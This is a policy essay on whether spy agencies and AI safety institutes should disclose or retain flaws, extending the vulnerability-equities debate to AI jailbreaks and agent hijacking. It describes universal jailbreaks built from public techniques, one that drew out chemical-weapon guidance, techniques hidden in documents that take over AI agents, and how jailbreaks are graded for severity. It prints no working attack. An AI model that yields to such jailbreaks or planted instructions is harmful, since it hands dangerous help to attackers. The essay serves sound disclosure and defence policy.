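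The former White House official concluded that earlier disclosure would have made little difference. He wrote that no warning would have got the obsolete Windows XP out of hospitals or made them install patches promptly. The argument about Windows XP is mostly irrelevant, because the National Audit Office found that most of the infected health service devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. The argument about slow patching is much stronger, because NotPetya came 15 weeks after the patch and more than six weeks after WannaCry made headlines around the world, and millions of computers still lacked the patch in late 2018.

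If the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, hospitals would have had five years to install the patch instead of two months. The Conversation's *Should spies use secret software vulnerabilities?* argues that this would have protected many more people. That seems right, because over five years some hospitals would have replaced their computers or installed a later update that included the patch, though others would still have ignored it.

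Earlier disclosure might also have left criminals without a ready-made exploit. WannaCry appeared 28 days after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. After Microsoft patched BlueKeep, a flaw with no leaked exploit, almost four months passed before a public exploit appeared. This single comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that an agency does more harm by building a reliable exploit and losing it than by only failing to report a flaw. EternalBlue may simply have been easier to use.

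Disclosure also works better when officials explain why a patch is urgent. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, thought that the NSA's warning to Microsoft had worked but that no senior official had told the public how serious the flaw was. The NSA did better with the BlueKeep flaw two years later, when it published its own advice to install the patch.

Even the late disclosure of EternalBlue did a lot of good. Schneier credits the NSA's warning with preventing "a true disaster", because without it the Shadow Brokers would have published a working exploit for a flaw that had no patch. This was partly luck, since the NSA found out about the theft in time and the thieves waited until a month after the patch to publish.

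### Why the case may be stronger for AI flaws

An agency that keeps a Windows flaw can use it against foreign officials, many of whom use Windows. A flaw in ChatGPT or Claude would be less useful to the agency, because a ministry in Moscow or Beijing has good reason not to send its work to an American company's servers. But Americans use these models at work and at home. Such a flaw is therefore too dangerous to keep by Aitel and Tait's own test.

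This argument is strongest for the United States, where most of the companies that work with CAISI and AISI are based. Britain has a smaller AI industry to protect, but its hospitals and offices use the same models. The argument is weaker for open-weight models and for the software that runs AI agents, because people in rival countries use those too.

Keeping a jailbreak secret also leaves other people free to get the same dangerous help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the terrorist group Boko Haram is reportedly training its members to jailbreak AI models to plan attacks and design explosives, and that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. A government that knows how to get weapons advice out of a model and doesn't tell the developer risks such groups finding the same method.

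A government that kept a jailbreak secret would get very little in return. EternalBlue gave the NSA intelligence that the agency's supporters could weigh against the danger to everyone else. But an American agency doesn't need a jailbreak that draws out instructions for a chemical weapon, because it has its own experts. This is probably the best reason to treat jailbreaks more strictly than software vulnerabilities, though it doesn't apply to flaws that would let a spy hijack a foreign official's AI agent.

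Governments may also be the only finders who can easily get a developer's attention. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any real channel for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programs. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. CAISI now has an agreement with the company and would presumably get a better response. If CAISI kept quiet about a jailbreak, the developer might not learn of it from anyone else.

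A stolen jailbreak could be even easier to use than EternalBlue, because some jailbreaks are text that a person with no technical skill can paste into a chat window. But the developer of a hosted model could start blocking a leaked jailbreak for every user within days, without waiting for hospitals to install a patch. A leak of hoarded jailbreaks would therefore probably do less lasting damage than the Shadow Brokers leak did, unless the jailbreaks worked on open-weight models.

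### Whether the need for access restrains spy agencies

Disclosing flaws to developers is in AISI's and CAISI's own interest. They do their best work with inside help that developers give voluntarily. An institute that kept a flaw secret for an intelligence agency would risk losing that help and knowing less about later models.

The risk exists only if the developer finds out. A tester who leaves a jailbreak out of a report may leave no sign of it, and the developer might learn of it years later through a leak. Even then, the developer could hesitate to shut out a government that buys its products and can restrict their use, as the Commerce Department did with Claude Fable 5.

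An intelligence agency has much less to lose. It can use a commercial model as an ordinary customer, through a front company if necessary. Without inside help, and with the risk that the developer might ban its accounts, it would probably find fewer flaws than AISI does. But any flaw it did find would work against the defenses that real users face, and the agency would owe the developer nothing.

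The NSA doesn't seem to need its own department to be on good terms with a developer to use its model, either. The newsletter Resilient Cyber relayed reports that the agency was using Mythos even though the Pentagon, which the NSA belongs to, had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. It also mentioned a Bloomberg report that an unauthorized group had gained access to Mythos through a contractor. If an unauthorized group could get access to one of the most closely held models in the world, a foreign intelligence service probably could too.

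The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw a government's access to it, because anyone can download the model. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and AISI and CAISI jointly tested its hacking abilities. AISI and CAISI could keep a flaw in Kimi K3 secret without worrying that Moonshot would shut them out, so they would need some other reason to tell the company, such as protecting the people who use its models.

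The access argument is therefore a good reason for AISI and CAISI to disclose what they find, but a poor one for the NSA or GCHQ to do so. It is also a reason for the institutes to keep their findings from the spy agencies, because a developer that discovered its confidential test results in a spying operation would probably not care which part of the government had used them.

### Telling one developer and not its rivals

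Telling only one developer about a flaw can leave much of the danger in place. If a jailbreak works on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and AISI reports it only to OpenAI, an attacker whom OpenAI blocks can switch to Gemini or Claude. OpenAI's staff would also know a way to break their competitors' safeguards that the competitors' own engineers didn't know about.

Secrecy agreements can make this worse. OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programs for biological, chemical and nuclear jailbreaks, and they require outside researchers who take part to sign non-disclosure agreements. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it isn't clear whether a researcher who has signed one may warn a second company about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. Outsiders can't tell from the institutes' announcements whether government testers face the same problem.

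Developers could pass on the warning themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has arranged an agreement for sharing such information among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The companies don't publish how much they share, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to. A company has little commercial reason to warn a rival quickly about a weakness they both have, so a government probably shouldn't rely on developers to pass on its most serious findings.

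Some of Anthropic's newer terms are better. Its program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 doesn't require a non-disclosure agreement and lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. AISI and CAISI could ask for the right to notify other affected companies in all their agreements with developers.

Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute, has taken reports of software flaws that affect several vendors, worked with all those vendors on fixes and delayed publication until the fixes were out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for AI.

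An institute could try a serious jailbreak on each major model and send each developer only the results for its own product. If testers had developed the jailbreak against an OpenAI model, for example, Google would learn which input had beaten its own safeguards, but not how OpenAI's worked. The testers would have to be able to describe the method without using OpenAI's secrets, which would rule out some of the attacks they developed with inside help. But attacks that rely heavily on one company's design are also the least likely to work on another's.

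Telling the developer is harder to justify when the government doesn't trust it. A jailbreak that works on Kimi K3, which is made by the Chinese company Moonshot, might also work on an American model. If it did, telling Moonshot before that model was fixed would give the company a working attack on it. The institute could reasonably tell the American developer first and Moonshot after the fix. This would leave Moonshot's users exposed for longer, and some of them would be American or British companies.

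## The case for a formal decision process that covers AI flaws

No published rule written for AI flaws binds AISI, CAISI or the spy agencies. A formal process would establish who decides whether to disclose a flaw and how quickly they must decide, and leave a record that inspectors could read. Several experts want such a process, though they disagree about who should run it and which flaws it should cover.

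### What the reformers propose

Healey and Daniel expect a flood of vulnerabilities found with AI, and they want to change the existing process for software. They recall that the NSA's hackers wanted to tell the vendor about some flaws because they considered them so dangerous. The offensive side of government evidently doesn't want to keep every flaw secret, which should make reform easier.

In July, Healey (2026) wrote in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* that AI may soon make widespread vulnerabilities the main driver of security incidents again. In January 2003, the SQL Slammer worm did so much damage that the investment bank where he worked cut off its internet access for a week while staff patched the flaw. If such attacks are returning, a retained flaw in common software endangers more people than it did in 2017, and the board should be quicker to disclose.

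The security company Rapid7 has also called for updates to the VEP, along with a standard way for AI developers to disclose what their models can do. A paper whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for a national and international effort involving vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency response organizations. Such an effort would be hard to arrange between the United States and China, since both now have AI that can find vulnerabilities and reasons to keep some of those vulnerabilities secret.

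These proposals mostly concern flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, but flaws in AI models could overload a board just as easily. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one of them took part in research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. One such project could produce more cases than the VEP board seems to have handled in all of 2023.

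CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to jointly run a separate process for jailbreaks. Officials would reproduce each newly reported jailbreak, try variations on it and test it on models from across the industry. They would then grade its severity, share the result within the government and decide when it would be safe to make it public. The two agencies would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

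The government's response would depend on the jailbreak's grade. A patch might be enough for a mild jailbreak, while worse ones could require broader repairs to the safeguards, identity checks on users or withdrawing the model. CNAS also suggests that if a jailbreak enabled many more people to launch cyberattacks, officials could help the likely targets strengthen their systems. This is a good idea because it would protect people even when the developer couldn't repair the model.

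However, the plan barely addresses the conflict between disclosing flaws and keeping them. CNAS sets no deadline for telling the developer and no limit on what the NSA may do with a jailbreak in the meantime. It presumably assumes the developer would be told quickly, since patching is the first response it lists. But the NSA is a spy agency as well as a defender, and under this plan it would receive tested and graded jailbreaks for every major model.

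Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give the work to an independent clearinghouse. It would accept reports from users and researchers all year, grade them by one standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The developers would have a limited period to fix the problem, after which the researcher could publish and collect a developer-funded reward. The clearinghouse would then release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the repairs took.

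The two men want this partly because developers now grade reports themselves, often by criteria outsiders can't see. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers before release. He says these developers still dispute the severity of its findings and decide alone when to fix the flaws. Developers may also have a legal reason to ignore a report, because a written record of a danger could help someone who later sued them. FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers from MIT, Stanford and other American universities released in July 2026, is already a start on the clearinghouse. It feeds reports of AI flaws into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process for software.

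A clearinghouse would clearly help outside researchers, but it would also give governments more jailbreaks. If officials learned of a jailbreak at the same time as the model's developers, an intelligence agency could use it until the developers fixed it, and could keep using it against copies of an open-weight model after that. A promise like the one the NCSC makes to people who report software flaws would remove most of this risk.

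Both the clearinghouse and the CNAS process are designed mainly for jailbreaks that somebody reports. The decision is harder when a government team finds a jailbreak and an intelligence agency wants to keep it. The VEP exists to settle such disputes over software vulnerabilities, and it may already apply to AI.

### Whether the American charter covers a jailbreak

*Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) applies the VEP to "newly discovered and not publicly known vulnerabilities in information systems and technologies". A lawyer could argue that this includes jailbreaks. ChatGPT is an information system, and it doesn't matter that OpenAI runs it on its own computers, because the White House fact sheet that came with the charter refers to a flaw in a company's "product or service" (quoted in MDL, *The New Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process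 Charter*, 2017).

The policy's purpose supports the same reading. The US government wrote the charter to protect the public's interest in cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and the American economy. A jailbreak that turns a capable model into a hacking assistant threatens all of these. A classifier that blocks requests for malware is also a security control, so a way around it resembles a way around a password check.

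The opposing argument is that a jailbreak doesn't break into anything. The user types text and the model answers, which is what the product is for, and nobody loses data or control of a computer. On this view, a jailbreak is more like talking a pharmacist into selling a restricted drug than like burgling the pharmacy. An agency could claim that much of the industry agrees, because several leading developers exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programs.

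The words "newly discovered and not publicly known" are also a problem. Many of the universal jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe combine publicly known techniques. The combination may be new, but an agency that wanted to avoid the board could say that it had discovered nothing.

The broad reading seems better for jailbreaks that help with hacking, and it is clearly right for flaws that let an attacker take over someone else's AI agent. The case for it is much weaker for jailbreaks that produce instructions for biological weapons, because they have little to do with cybersecurity, even though they could be the most dangerous kind.

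The charter clearly covers the two software vulnerabilities CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, but on the narrow reading it might not cover the hijacking technique that made them dangerous.

This ambiguity makes it easier to keep flaws secret, because an agency that wanted to keep a jailbreak could adopt the narrow reading and never submit it to the board. Britain has a similar problem. GCHQ's process can consider flaws from elsewhere in government, which might include AISI, but GCHQ published it in 2018 with software in mind.

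The White House could fix this by adding AI flaws to the charter, but it would have to define them carefully. Anthropic made Fable 5's classifiers block many harmless requests to be surer of catching harmful ones. Someone who bypasses those classifiers to get help with ordinary debugging has technically beaten a safeguard but gained nothing dangerous.

A revised charter would do better to define an AI flaw by the harm it makes possible, judged on a public scale, than to rely on a company's own categories. Anthropic, for example, sorts requests about cybersecurity into four classes. The most dangerous includes ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems, and the mildest includes installing patches and reading logs. If the charter applied only to jailbreaks that reach the more dangerous of these classes, Anthropic could change what officials had to disclose by editing its own policy.

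### Two ways to grade a jailbreak

CNAS and a group of technology companies have each proposed such a scale. Anthropic began the industry version in June 2026 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, which gives trusted organizations Anthropic's strongest hacking models for defensive work. Anthropic published a longer draft in July. The two scales use similar criteria under different names.

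| Question | Think-tank scale | Industry draft |
|---|---|---|
| How many kinds of forbidden request does the jailbreak work for? | Universality | Breadth of capability gain |
| How dangerous is the help it produces? | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| Does it keep working through long conversations and agentic tasks? | Depth | No separate score |
| How easily can other people get hold of it? | Diffusion | Discoverability |
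| How much skill does it take to turn it into an attack? | No separate score | Ease of weaponization |

Depth deserves its own score because a jailbreak that fails after one answer is little use in a long cyberattack. The CNAS scale also applies to any kind of harm, while the industry draft covers only hacking.

The industry draft is more precise about how to reach a grade. Assessors score the jailbreak on each of the four measures and add up the scores. The total puts it in one of five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) bands, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may not lower the result, but they may raise it, for example if no repair is likely soon or if the model has revealed a new and very dangerous flaw in widely used software.

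Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is automatically placed in the lowest band. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability. A jailbreak that let someone use a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

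This is a sensible way for a developer to decide what to repair first. It also means a jailbreak's grade can fall without anyone fixing it, because other models have caught up. An equities board that reviewed retained flaws once a year would often rely on outdated grades.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released the first version of a common industry framework for grading AI jailbreaks. According to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026), it grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, measures close to those in Anthropic's draft. Kumari's *Explained* describes the framework as covering attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards, so it doesn't give governments a grade for a jailbreak that helps with a biological weapon.

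Both the CNAS scale and Anthropic's draft have a flaw that would matter a great deal to an equities board: each rates a jailbreak lower on one measure when few people know about it. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A technique that testers could find with standard effort scores higher, and one that is already public scores higher still, according to IT Brief. The CNAS scale likewise puts a jailbreak known to a single sophisticated team at the low end of its diffusion measure.

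An agency would therefore lower a jailbreak's grade by keeping it secret, and could then cite the low grade as a reason to continue. This does no harm when a developer uses the scale, because the developer already knows about the jailbreak and can fix it. A government board should instead grade each jailbreak as if it had already been published. This would probably exaggerate the danger in some cases, but a board deciding whether to keep a jailbreak secret should consider what would happen if it leaked.

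Experience with software vulnerabilities is a reason not to rely too much on any score. CVSS, the standard measure for these vulnerabilities, runs from 0 to 10. It doesn't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected computer is reachable from the internet, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. CISA has stopped using CVSS to set repair deadlines for federal agencies and now uses a method that considers each flaw's circumstances.

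Jailbreaks need the same treatment, because a grade for the technique alone would not reflect how much the harm depends on what the model can access. Resilient Cyber points out that the same technique is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot but an emergency in an agent that can change a company's production systems.

It also matters who maintains the scale, because companies that grade their own models' failures have a reason to grade them gently. The newsletter Resilient Cyber favors a body such as OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software security risks and is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Its author helped found the scoring project, so he isn't neutral, but he is right that outsiders would trust an independent scale more. Governments could also more easily defend a decision that didn't rest on the developer's own grade.

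### A jailbreak that works on three companies' models

An invented case shows how much the existing charter would help a board decide. Suppose CAISI's testers are working on an unreleased model from an American company called Alder. With Alder's confidential help, they find a universal jailbreak that gets the model to assist with hacking and keeps working through long tasks. They find that it also works on a model hosted by Alder's American rival, Birch, and on an open-weight model from a Chinese company, Cedar. Some American hospitals run Cedar's model on their own computers. The NSA hears about the jailbreak and asks to keep it.

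AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot, and found it well behind the best models at hacking, according to Aspen Digital. But a researcher had already used it to find new vulnerabilities in real software. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports on wider concerns about such models.

The first of the charter's four groups of criteria is defense. A board judging a Windows flaw can start by asking who uses Windows, because those are the people at risk. It can't judge a flaw in Alder's AI model this way, because the flaw could also endanger people who don't use the model. For example, someone could use the model to plan an attack on a bank that has never bought one. The board can learn from the number of Alder's customers how many people could misuse the model, but almost nothing about how many could be hurt.

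The defensive case for telling Alder and Birch is still strong, because both can change their safeguards for every user at once. Telling Cedar would do less good, because it couldn't repair the copies in American hospitals. Attackers can also cheaply strip the refusals out of an open-weight model, so the jailbreak gives them little they couldn't already get from Cedar's model.

Under the industry draft's severity scale, the same jailbreak might count as high for Alder's model and informational for Cedar's. The grade for Alder's model also depends on Cedar's, because anything attackers can already get from Cedar's model doesn't count as a gain. If Cedar releases a much better model next month, the jailbreak of Alder's model becomes less severe, even though it produces the same answers. The charter has no rule for choosing among several grades for one flaw. The board should probably use the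 highest, since it is deciding whether to keep the whole technique secret.

The intelligence criteria can favor disclosure for one model and secrecy for another. The NSA doesn't need Alder's model to explain hacking. But suppose the same technique, hidden in a document, could take control of agents built on Cedar's model, and a foreign ministry used such agents. The jailbreak would then be valuable in the way a Windows flaw is. The board could tell Alder and Birch and let the NSA keep using the technique against Cedar's model, since the charter lets it limit disclosure to selected organizations. But engineers at two companies would then know the technique and could easily reveal it through a research paper or a visible change to their products.

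The testers' inside access also creates a risk that is hard to place in any of the four groups. If the NSA turned the result into a spying tool, Alder and other developers might stop cooperating with CAISI. The board could treat this as a commercial harm, but it would hurt the government's own defenders most. The board rarely faces this problem with software, because the NSA can usually examine software without the vendor's help.

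Commercial considerations don't settle much either. Telling Alder first would give it a head start over Birch, and telling both at once might reveal Alder's secrets. A public warning that named only Alder would send customers to Birch, whose model has the same weakness. Helping Cedar would improve a foreign competitor's product, but without that help Cedar's American customers would be left with a worse one.

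Finally, the board has to consider allies and China. If AISI had helped find the jailbreak, as it might in a joint test, British officials would have their own views about disclosure, and American officials might not be able to stop them from telling the developers. If AISI had found it alone and shared it under a memorandum with conditions attached, the exception for flaws shared by foreign governments could keep it from reaching the board. Anything CAISI told Cedar might also reach Chinese intelligence.

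The charter's presumption in favor of disclosure would probably still be right for Alder and Birch. They should hear on the same day, and CAISI should check their repairs. The board would have to decide the rest itself, including when to tell Cedar and how to warn the hospitals. It could reasonably let the NSA argue for delaying the report to Cedar if the agency named a specific target and accepted a deadline, but it shouldn't let that argument delay the reports to the American companies.

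### Objections to a formal process

Critics may doubt that another secret board would achieve much. The Open Technology Institute had long wanted to reform what it called a "highly secretive process", and it welcomed the White House's publication of the VEP charter in *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017). Since then the public has seen a count of disclosures for only one year. If the government simply added jailbreaks to the same process, outsiders might learn no more than they know now.

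This is a good reason to demand more than a charter. The government could publish how many AI flaws it found, how many it reported within a week and how many it retained, without describing any of them. An inspector with access to the files, like the one in Britain, could examine individual decisions. Developers could check the number reported against the reports they received, but checking the number retained would require the inspector.

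A central collection of jailbreaks would also attract thieves. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), commentators have raised this worry about Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI. They also doubt that the CERT Coordination Center can handle reports as fast as AI produces them. Both concerns apply to the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want, and the risk of theft applies at least as much to a store of jailbreaks shared with the NSA.

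The theft of EternalBlue shows that the clearinghouse's records could be stolen too, but officials could reduce the danger by keeping very little. Once the affected developers had confirmed their repairs, the clearinghouse could delete the working text of a jailbreak and keep only a general description and a grade. A thief would then find mostly flaws that developers were still repairing. Jailbreaks of open-weight models would be the exception, because they can keep working indefinitely.

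Delay is a more practical objection. Even an undisputed flaw can take about thirteen working days to get through the VEP, whereas OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one working day. If CAISI had needed the board's permission to disclose them, the agent could have remained open to attack for more than two weeks.

The solution is to make disclosure the default. CAISI and AISI would immediately report the flaws they found, as they seem to do now, and the board would meet only when an agency wanted to keep a flaw secret. If the board missed its deadline, the agency would have to disclose the flaw. This would also help officials handle the large number of flaws expected, since they would review only the few that an agency wanted to keep.

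An intelligence agency might complain that automatic disclosure could destroy an operation before the agency had a chance to object. This would rarely matter for a jailbreak, which the agency has little use for, but the loss could be larger for a flaw that lets it take over foreign officials' AI agents. A pause of one business day before disclosure, which is the VEP's deadline in urgent cases, would be a fair compromise.

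Perhaps the most troubling objection is that a process for deciding which AI flaws to keep would make keeping them look normal. Today, CAISI can tell developers that it helps companies fix their models. If the White House created a board that could order CAISI to stay silent, CAISI would have to admit that it might not always help. Developers would be right to worry, especially if the NSA helped run the process, as CNAS recommends.

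Without a formal process, an agency can still keep AI flaws secret, and it can make that decision alone, as the NSA did with software vulnerabilities between 2010 and 2013. A review board at least gives other departments a chance to object.

The government could answer most of the objection by deciding in advance which AI flaws no agency may retain. These should include any flaw that testers found with a developer's confidential help, any flaw that an outsider reported to get it fixed, and any jailbreak that helps people make biological or chemical weapons, however the government learned of it. The board would then mainly review flaws in foreign models and flaws that let someone hijack an AI agent, where an intelligence agency has a serious argument for retaining them.

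These limits would be dependable only if Congress put them into law, because a president can rewrite almost all of the VEP. Developers don't need to wait for Congress. They give CAISI and AISI access voluntarily, so they could require a written promise to disclose every flaw as a condition of the next agreement.

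## Whether others will find the same flaw, and whether reporting it fixes anything

Much of the dispute over disclosure is about two factual questions, how likely someone else is to find a flaw that an agency keeps secret and how much harm reporting it to the maker would prevent. People who agree on everything else can reach opposite conclusions because they guess differently about the answers.

### A rule for keeping a flaw

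A simple inequality shows how the two facts combine. An agency should keep a flaw only if

V > q × f × L

V is the value of using the flaw. L is the loss the public could expect if somebody else found it, q is the chance that somebody else will find it while the agency keeps it secret, and f is the share of L that reporting the flaw to the maker would prevent.

Suppose the expected loss from a flaw in a popular router (L) is $1 billion, the chance that someone else finds it within a year (q) is 10 percent, and the share of owners who would install a patch in time (f) is 50 percent. Then q × f × L is 0.10 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $50 million, and the agency should keep the flaw for that year only if the intelligence is worth more than that. If the chance of discovery were 1 percent, the threshold would be $5 million. If no owner would ever install the patch, f would be zero and almost any use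 of the flaw would justify keeping it.

Nobody can estimate the value of intelligence with much confidence, and L is a guess too. But the rule makes it easier to see what each side has to prove. Someone who calls a flaw NOBUS is claiming that q is close to zero. The former White House official who thought earlier disclosure of EternalBlue would have made little difference was claiming that f was small. Ledgett's argument about protecting troops is about V.

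V should include only what the agency couldn't learn another way, plus any damage that disclosure would do to its past operations. L is an average because a criminal who finds the flaw may attack with it, while an honest researcher will probably report it. q should include theft, since a thief learns the same secret as an independent finder. EternalBlue, for example, did its damage after it was stolen. Rediscovery studies leave theft out, so in that respect they make secrecy look safer than it is.

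### RAND's 207 exploits

The best-known estimate of q comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart 2017), a RAND study of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Ablon and Bogart got the data from a private group of vulnerability researchers, whom they call BUSBY, and thought the collection was fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might hold.

The researchers checked what had happened by March 2016 to the flaw behind each exploit. Outsiders had found and disclosed 75 of the flaws, usually in a security patch, and 66 were still secret and present in current software. Another 21 had disappeared from new versions because programmers rewrote the code, apparently without noticing a security problem. Thirteen were in products whose makers no longer issued updates. BUSBY itself had disclosed some of the rest, and the status of the others was uncertain.

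Two of their results are widely quoted. Outsiders discover about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a given stockpile in a year, and the average exploit lasts 6.9 years. The two figures come from different calculations, so one can't treat the 5.7 percent as the yearly risk and multiply it over the 6.9 years.

To get the yearly figure, Ablon and Bogart divided the 14 years into 365-day windows. They removed the flaws that had become public by the end of each window and calculated their share of the stockpile. The median share was 5.76 percent. With 90-day windows, the median fell to 0.87 percent, and when they treated all 14 years as one window, the share was about 40 percent.

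The researchers estimated how long exploits last using survival analysis, a method from medical research that accounts for patients still alive when a study ends. It suited their sample of 127 exploits because many were still secret. They estimated that a quarter of exploits last no more than 1.51 years, half last no more than 5.07 years, and a quarter last more than 9.53 years. To calculate an average, they had to extrapolate beyond their data by assuming that the risk of discovery stays constant. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average is 5.39 to 8.84 years.

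If outsiders found 5.7 percent of the flaws each year, they would find about a third within 6.9 years (1 − 0.943^6.9 ≈ 0.33), but the survival curve shows half of them gone in about five years. If the risk is constant, an average life of 6.9 years implies about a 13.5 percent chance of discovery each year (1 − e^(−1/6.9)) and a 63 percent chance by 6.9 years.

The gap has at least two causes. Some years were much worse for BUSBY than others, and a median gives little weight to the bad ones. The yearly calculation also counted flaws that had disappeared when code was rewritten or whose status was unknown, while the survival analysis left them out. The survival figure may therefore be somewhat high for a whole stockpile, and the median is probably too low for an agency that plans to keep a flaw for years. The study seems to support a yearly risk between 6 and 14 percent.

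BUSBY had bought nine of its exploits from outsiders, and seven of these became public, after an average of 521 days. The sample is tiny, but it adds to the case against exempting flaws bought under non-disclosure agreements from the American review. Ablon and Bogart also checked whether some kinds of flaws stay secret longer, comparing them by operating system, type of programming error and whether the source code was public. They found no significant difference, though they had too few cases to rule one out. Their data therefore don't support the idea that an agency can tell from a flaw's type whether it will stay secret.

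Logan Brown, who ran the exploit seller Exodus Intelligence, gave a much shorter average life for zero-day exploits, closer to one year, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. His experience may not be a reliable measure of rediscovery, because Exodus had announced in 2016 that it would tell vendors about the vulnerabilities in its customer feed after 90 days.

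### When two people report the same bug

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,679 vulnerabilities that people had already reported and counted how many a second, independent party had also reported. They used reported vulnerabilities because they had no secret exploits to study. The flaws were in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the OpenSSL encryption library, and almost all were serious.

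A second party had reported 12.7 percent of the flaws. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14.0 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. OpenSSL had 2 duplicates among 57 flaws, or 3.5 percent.

The first version of the study, published in July 2017, gave a higher rate of 15 to 20 percent a year, as Naked Security reported. The three researchers corrected it in October because many of the apparent duplicates in Chrome had come from Google's automatic testing system, which sometimes filed the same bug twice, or from one person reporting a bug more than once.

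Herr and colleagues also withdrew a more dramatic suggestion from the July version, that rediscovery of vulnerabilities the government kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They had calculated that figure by combining their rediscovery rates with an estimate of the NSA's stockpile. They dropped it because no public research shows how the government's vulnerabilities differ from the ones in their data.

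The 12.7 percent is also not quite a yearly risk, because the researchers could see a second discovery only between the first report and the fix. Hardly anyone reports a flaw again once the vendor has released a patch. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the duplicates reported within a year came in the first month. When an agency keeps a flaw secret, no patch ends that period, and people may go on finding the flaw for years.

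The records also miss some duplicates. Two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL credits only one. Other errors inflate the count of independent discoveries. Some bounty hunters send in the same flaw under several names, and researchers who follow one another's work aren't fully independent.

The two studies differ mainly because they looked at different flaws and different finders. BUSBY chose flaws that it could turn into working exploits, most of them in closed-source software such as Microsoft's, and Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found the same flaws. The browser and Android flaws in the other study were found by many bug hunters, who often use the same tools on the same code, so more duplicates are to be expected. The 13.5 percent implied by RAND's average lifespan is probably close to the other study's 12.7 percent only by coincidence, because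 the two figures measure different things.

Neither team could measure how often a hostile state or a criminal secretly finds a flaw that the government holds, which is what a disclosure board most needs to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raised this objection to the RAND study. Ablon and Bogart themselves saw reasons why the overlap between two spy agencies could be high or low. Both agencies may look for the same kinds of flaws with the same techniques, which would increase the overlap. But each needs only a few ways into any one target, so neither has much reason to search it thoroughly, which would reduce the overlap.

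The only evidence about vulnerabilities the NSA has kept is slight and comes from the Shadow Brokers' leak. Herr and colleagues note that the leak included five serious vulnerabilities, one of which someone else had already discovered and used. That would be a rediscovery rate of 20 percent, but nobody outside the agency knows how those five compare with the rest of its collection.

### How a yearly risk adds up

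If the chance that someone else finds the flaw in any one year is a constant r, the chance that someone finds it within t years is 1 − (1 − r)^t, so a small yearly risk can add up to a large one over several years.

| Yearly chance | Where it comes from | Within 3 years | Within 6.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Median year for the RAND exploits | 16% | 33% |
| 12.7% | Duplicate reports, all four programs | 33% | 61% |
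| 13.5% | Average life of the RAND exploits | 35% | 63% |
| 15% | Low end of the withdrawn 2017 range | 39% | 67% |
| 21.9% | Duplicate reports, Android | 52% | 82% |

The rows for duplicate reports assume that a rate from a short reporting window would repeat every year, which goes beyond what the data show, so they are useful mostly as a check on intuition. Even in the most favorable row, an agency has only a two-in-three chance of keeping a flaw to itself for as long as the average RAND exploit lasted. The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years, and over five years the two RAND figures imply a chance of between about 25 and 52 percent that someone else would find a given flaw.

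These figures strengthen the case for limiting how long an agency can keep a flaw. At 13.5 percent a year, the risk that someone else finds it is about 7 percent over the six months that Schneier would allow and about 25 percent over the two years that Aitel and Tait say an agency needs. They argued this partly because reliable exploits are very hard to write, but BUSBY's researchers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a fully working exploit, and only a tenth of the exploits took more than 90 days. These figures don't include the time an agency needs to fit the exploit into an operation, but a team that fast would have most of the six months left for it.

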